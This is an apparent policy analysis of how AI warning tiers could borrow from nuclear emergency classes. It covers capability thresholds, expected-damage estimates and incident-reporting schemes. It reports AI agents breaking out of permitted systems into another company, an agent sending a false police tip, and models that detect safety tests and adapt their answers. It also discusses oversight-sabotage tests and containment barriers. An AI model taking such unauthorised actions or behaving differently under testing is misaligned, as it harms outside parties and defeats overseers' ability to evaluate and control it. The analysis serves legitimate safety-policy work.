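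Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts, so their totals may be too low.

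The human experts also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This makes thresholds harder to set, because they usually concern capabilities that no model has shown yet. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons more useful, such as which step of an attack AI helps most.

### From a capability to billions of dollars

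Halstead and Righetti of GovAI began with a precisely defined capability. It is reached when a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working full-time for three months with access to AI, can write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw) for widely used software. The exploit must take control of a computer without its owner clicking on anything. Halstead and Righetti then asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters in each round how much damage worms would do if AI made this possible.

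The answer was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added expected damage from the first major worm. Such worms caused average damage on the order of $1 billion a year between 2009 and 2025. Each group's 90 per cent interval spanned one to two orders of magnitude. An error of that size on the nuclear dose scale would move a plant by one or two emergency classes.

Working backwards from this result gives an illustrative threshold. Assume that the added damage is proportional to the share of hackers who gain the ability, and that society will accept $1 billion of added damage a year. If a share of 25 per cent adds $1 billion, the threshold is 25 per cent. If it adds $10 billion, the threshold is 2.5 per cent. This tenfold range ignores the wider intervals around each estimate, but a developer could still use it, unlike a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", to decide to start testing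 well before one hacker in four can do the job.

The estimate is for a model that anyone can download and that has no safeguards. Most respondents expected safeguards to lower the risk, but they disagreed about how much. The study's median expert expected the capability in 2031, and its median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought a dramatic improvement in writing exploits in 2026.

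Worms are also an unusually easy case for deriving a threshold, because the hard part is one narrow skill. That is one reason Halstead and Righetti chose them. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), Matthew van der Merwe starts instead with a stated harm of $100 billion. He estimates that to cause that much harm, an attack on the grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. He found no single technical skill that is the obstacle to such an attack. In cases like this, even an agreed level of harm doesn't point to one capability that a developer could test for.

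### What would play the part of dose for AI research?

Planners can estimate the dose from a radioactive release, and the deaths expected from that dose. A developer can try to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but no coefficient converts a fivefold speedup into deaths or dollars.

One candidate for the missing quantity is the time during which a dangerous capability exists without adequate safeguards. Suppose that at the normal pace, developers see the first signs of such a capability six months before it arrives, and that the safeguards take six months to build. They are ready just in time. If progress is five times as fast, the signs come only 1.2 months ahead:

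6 − 6 ÷ 5 = 4.8 months without safeguards

At twice the normal pace, the gap is three months. For the worm capability, the gap is 4.8 months, or 40 per cent of a year, which at $1 billion to $10 billion a year comes to $0.4 billion to $4 billion. These figures are illustrative, but they show that acceleration can in principle be linked to harm, at least for misuse.

The same speedup can produce very different gaps. If AI also helps staff build the safeguards in two months instead of six, the fivefold pace leaves a gap of less than a month. If the developer keeps the model inside the company until the safeguards are ready, outsiders can't misuse it during the gap unless someone steals it. The pace of research alone is therefore not enough to estimate harm, just as a release rate is not enough to estimate offsite dose without knowing the weather.

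This measure is of little use for the other main danger, that people lose control of an AI system. That harm could begin inside the laboratory, and there are no past cases to use in estimating its size. Jackson and colleagues cover only part of the risk. SaferAI's researchers explain in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online post about their nine models, that they take a more qualitative approach to it. So for research automation, the part of the chain with the most serious possible harm has no numerical estimates.

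### False precision

Multiplication makes uncertain guesses look more exact than they are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a simple version of the chain:

chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse does harm

Suppose the three guesses are 20, 20 and 10 per cent. Their product is 0.4 per cent, which looks more precise than it is. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.015 to 11 per cent.

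Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's post, raised a deeper objection. He expected better results from describing the AI model to experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do. He argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modellers have hidden that disagreement by choosing a structure themselves. He also thought the structure left out effects that could change the answer completely, such as attacks multiplying once they become profitable or defenders spending more as losses grow.

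SaferAI's researchers conceded much of this. Their models treat the factors as independent, a common assumption that Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Dropping it adds work, because experts might have to estimate how strongly each pair of factors is correlated, and ten factors form 45 pairs. But the researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer one broad question may each have a different scenario in mind. They cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but admitted that these might not apply to AI. Defenders also can't tell from a single total which part of the risk to work on.

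Halstead and Righetti used both methods. The groups broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about its parts, such as how willing states are to release worms, which is the opposite of the pattern Fabien feared. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the total, but the respondents had read a draft of the report before answering, which may have made their totals more similar.

The best reply to the charge of false precision is that capability thresholds already depend on the same guesses, which are left unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that labels such as High and Critical implicitly rank capabilities by probability times severity, and that developers should estimate both explicitly. In the worked example, a threshold at a success rate of 1.5 per cent is right only if there are 1,000 attempts and each success costs $20 million. If a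 company publishes the threshold without those figures, outsiders can't check the assumptions behind it.

SaferAI's researchers point to WASH-1400, the 1975 study that first applied probabilistic methods systematically to reactor safety. Critics attacked its estimates, and the NRC partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such events. This precedent is a good argument for publishing imperfect models, but a weaker one for trusting their estimates of total risk. Reactor analysts could list most of the ways a plant might fail, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for general-purpose AI.

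For now, developers would do better to use these models to check their capability thresholds than to calculate them. A company could publish the number of attempts a year, success rate and damage it assumed for each threshold. If attempts rose from 1,000 to 10,000 a year, readers could see that the threshold was out of date.

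## Would consequence or precursor tiers give better warning about AI capabilities?

Three developments in 2026 suggest that precursor tiers, which are based on early conditions, would give more notice than tiers based on harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI warned about a new model's hacking ability. Between February and August, the share of Anthropic's AI research that its own models led rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. None of these is known to have killed anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage. But a precursor tier works only if someone has set a threshold and is watching for it, which was true in just one of the three cases. Harm levels are still needed to decide how burdensome a response to a warning should be.

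### The case for harm

A tier defined by harm bases the warning on what people want to prevent, and it still applies when the technology changes. A tier set at $1 billion in losses covers an attack by one very capable model, by thousands of small ones, or by a kind of system that nobody has built yet. A test-score threshold may mean little once developers change how they build models. Officials who want to shut down a service that millions of people use can also defend the decision better with expected deaths or losses than with a score.

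Nobody seems to have argued in print that warnings about AI capabilities should depend on harm alone. Koessler and colleagues start from a limit on risk, but would have companies act mainly on capabilities. The closest legal examples are incident-reporting rules. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require harm to have occurred. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leave the developer's control, SB 53 counts this as a critical safety incident only when it leads to death, injury or property damage.

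High thresholds also miss moderate harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but stays below SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The EU's rules for financial firms use several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or a loss of €100,000, and require firms to add together incidents with the same cause. A harm-based tier for AI could copy this design and would then be triggered much earlier.

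Potential harm may be more useful for ranking AI models than for triggering warnings. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories set common hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would be based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, which depend on how far the harm from an accident could spread. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but research automation would not have its own level.

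### The case for earlier conditions

Gomez and colleagues make the most developed argument for acting before harm occurs. They think it is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. For example, a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next.

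Their scheme therefore escalates at once if a model helps with such a weapon, if its weights get out, or if the developer loses control of it. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. They tested the scheme on ten incidents, escalating five, giving two a lower-level alert and discarding three. The test was small and relied on the designers' own judgement.

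Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, proposes a broader trigger in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Developers would write down the claims that support releasing a model as safe, then report any event that weakens one of them. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled user without security training to exploit software flaws. If a researcher shows that it can, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the government, even if no attack has occurred. Ortega points out that nuclear power and aviation also count near misses as incidents. His proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

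Precursors can also be checked inside the company developing the AI, where the first signs usually appear. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) found that a US company had no duty to alert the government if it noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test. In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued broader but voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside. It also covers near misses. The agencies ask companies to share information on both incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

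In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) want companies to report standard indicators of research automation to governments and auditors, including how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. They suggest that governments could place independent auditors inside companies, as the NRC places resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so the idea has some support inside companies it would apply to.

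Choosing a precursor requires a forecast of harm, although supporters of precursors sometimes say that avoiding such forecasts is an advantage. Whoever chooses a precursor must believe that it tends to lead to harm. For nuclear plants, the NRC could check such beliefs by calculating the chance of core damage after each condition. Nobody can yet calculate the chance of harm after an AI agent leaves its test environment.

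### Fuel and barriers

A running reactor contains enough radioactive material to do great harm, but an emergency starts when a barrier containing that material fails. An AI capability level is more like the radioactive material, because it indicates how much harm is possible. Once one model has an ability, its successors will probably have it too, so a warning based only on capability may never switch off. An agent that gets out of its permitted systems is more like a failed barrier.

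This suggests a mixed scheme:

- The capability level decides which safeguards a model needs and how closely staff watch it.
- The loss of a safeguard triggers the alarm.
- The harm that could follow decides how serious the alarm is and how much the response may cost.

Nobody seems to have proposed this exact division for AI, but several proposals contain parts of it. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) sets early-warning "yellow lines" below the "red lines" that mark extreme risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) would use capability thresholds in the preparation and early-warning phases of China's emergency system, before the response phase. Gomez and colleagues combine immediate triggers with a severity scale. NIST, NSA and CISA define control incidents without reference to harm, then ask companies to score each incident's severity, partly by its effect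 on internal and external systems.

An example with invented numbers shows how harm could justify the cost of a response. Suppose a control incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to $10 billion in damage, and a pause would halve that chance:

0.001 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $5 million

A pause that costs less than $5 million is then worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives $50,000, which would pay for an investigation but probably not a pause. The probabilities would be rough guesses, with all the problems of today's risk models, but they would help staff decide which of two incidents deserves the more expensive response.

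### Three developments of 2026

The table shows when each kind of tier would have fired.

| Development | Harm of 50 deaths or $1 billion | Any harm outside the developer | Conditions inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | never | by 16 July | by 11 July with good monitoring, 20 July in practice |
| OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical cyber level | never | never | 7 August if doubt is enough, 1 September if the developer needs proof |
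| Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research | never | never | between February and August, if anyone had set a threshold |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had obtained private information from Hugging Face. A tier for agents that leave their permitted systems should have been triggered by 11 July, nine days before OpenAI recognised what had happened. The earliest public warning therefore came from Hugging Face, much as a survey team can find a release that a plant's instruments have missed.

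Other companies also missed early signs, which suggests that precursor tiers need good detection more than well-chosen thresholds. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers soon found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga lists some of the delays: one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which nobody noticed for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened.

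OpenAI's 7 August notice about Astra was only a preliminary assessment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but the company had already paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. After more tests, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. A rule that required proof would have delayed the warning by 25 days. A tier based on harm that had already happened would have given no warning, because Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack.

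OpenAI's warning that a model might have reached Critical, its highest capability level, was also late because it came almost four weeks after two models that OpenAI had not rated Critical broke into another company. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026), these were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A model's capability level is a poor guide to danger if its containment is weak.

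Anthropic published the 26 per cent figure for Claude's share of research in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure covers work that Claude does with only high-level human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The company reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, the threshold in its policy. Neither a tier based on acceleration nor one based on harm would have been triggered.

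A tier based on the share of research could have fired months earlier. Suppose Anthropic had set a threshold of 10 per cent. If the share rose in a straight line from 1 per cent in mid-February to 26 per cent in mid-August, it passed 10 per cent in late April. If it grew by the same percentage each month, it passed 10 per cent in late June. (Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March, which would make both dates a little later.)

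But nobody has shown that 10 per cent is a dangerous level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not proposed a value at which its metrics would trigger limits, and that none of those metrics measures how well staff understand the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes many indicators but leaves the question of how to respond to them for future research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that the field still lacks real-time indicators of rapid gains in capability.

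A better precursor might be the failure of human oversight. *Comprehension Audits* reviews a proposal to direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the normal checks catch it. A missed sabotage would be evidence of a failed barrier, regardless of how much of the research AI was doing. However, such tests need many attempts. If the checks catch all of 20 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because checks that miss 14 per cent of attempts have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 in a row. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 attempts without a miss.

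California may soon ask for some of this information. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November a state panel recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which reproduces much of the governor's announcement, says the state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Computing power is easier to measure than Claude's share of research, but it also needs a threshold before it can serve as a trigger.

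### When the harm can't be undone

Some harms may be irreversible by the time anyone can measure them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that people have to survive an emergency before they can learn from it. Chan and colleagues worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. They estimate that after AI automates all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if the returns to research stay at recent estimates and nothing else slows it. At that pace, a developer with 15 days to report an incident would make as much progress before the deadline as it now makes in 150 days. California's panel wants to cut the limit to 48 hours, which would reduce this to 20 days.

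AI warnings can use the same kind of trigger as nuclear ones, with an emergency declared before any release, but the nuclear response is harder to copy. People can evacuate the area around a reactor, but they can't get away from a model that has spread to computers around the world, and its developer can't switch off copies it doesn't control. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm. An AI alarm therefore has to come before the model gets out, whereas a nuclear alarm can still save people after a release has begun.

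California's panel also proposed letting officials order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. Officials would have to forecast harm to meet the first test, but a failure of the developer's controls might be enough to meet the second before anyone is hurt. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

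A shutdown order may still be too slow. Participants in a government workshop warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A nuclear plant's emergency scheme works over minutes and hours, and a person makes each declaration. For AI, it makes sense to let software stop a single agent or training run automatically, since staff can restart it after a false alarm. People should still decide on measures that affect the public, because a hospital or a power company may depend on the model.

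### When the tests run out of scale

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If its horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will be about 76 hours by December, nearly five times the longest horizon the tests can reliably measure.

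If a monitor's scale doesn't go high enough, nuclear engineers can set the threshold just below the top of the scale or find another instrument. For METR's tests, the first option would put the threshold at about 14 to 15 hours, which the best models have already passed, so the alarm would always be on. The second option could also work for AI, but a new test takes a long time to build. If a test had 50 tasks of 40 hours each, and three people tried each task to show how long it takes, their attempts would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of work for one person.

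Some tests are still hard enough to measure further progress. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. But in early December, the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried reports that OpenAI's models had solved what was described as the hardest UK cybersecurity test, and that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

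If a model performs worse when it detects a test, a low score is not good evidence that it lacks an ability. The monitor at Crystal River had a similar fault, because it would have purged itself during a severe release. Engineers could find and correct that fault by studying one instrument, but a model's response to being tested may change with every new version, so this part of the nuclear remedy doesn't transfer well to AI.

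Ceilings mainly weaken tiers based on capability. Tiers based on agents leaving their permitted systems, or on the damage agents cause, don't require testing how capable the agents are. This is another reason to trigger alarms when safeguards are lost.

### Alarms without harm

Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar. Its contributor puts the true number at over 80. That is about one case every four days, or every day and a half by the higher count. In about half of the cases, the agents reached someone outside the company. If every case had set off a public alarm, most people would probably have stopped paying attention to the alarms by August.

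The nuclear remedy of matching the response to the emergency class applies fairly well to AI. An AI scheme could also count three barriers: the limits on where an agent can act, the monitoring that would reveal a breach, and the ability to shut the agent down. A developer could handle the loss of one barrier internally, notify the government if it lost two, and declare the highest level if the remaining one was also threatened. Under this scheme, the Hugging Face attack would have required notification, because the limits and the monitoring had both failed but OpenAI could still stop its agents.

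These barriers are less independent than those at a nuclear plant, where the fuel cladding and the containment building are separate structures. A single mistake in setting up a test could remove both the limits and the monitoring. Developers would have to check for shared weaknesses before relying on a count of barriers.

Counting barriers doesn't help with harms that are always present. Heavy use of chatbots may damage some people's mental health every day, so a tier triggered by any such harm would always be active. Gomez and colleagues argue that a permanent trigger would make escalation meaningless, but that leaving the harm out of the tiers would hide it. They suggest following banks, which accept a certain level of fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed it.

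The same method could apply to control incidents. Thirty cases in four months is an average of 7.5 a month. If the cases were independent, a month with 15 or more would happen by chance about once in 100 months, so 15 would be a sensible level for an alarm. But better monitoring would also raise the count. A fixed baseline could also make a bad year look normal, so a single very serious incident should still trigger an alarm.

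A recent British figure would have passed a test of this kind. According to Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned about AI around the start of December, citing the fact that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The November figure was therefore more than six times the monthly average for that period. Some of the rise may reflect victims learning to recognise AI-assisted attacks, but it is large enough to justify investigating the cause.
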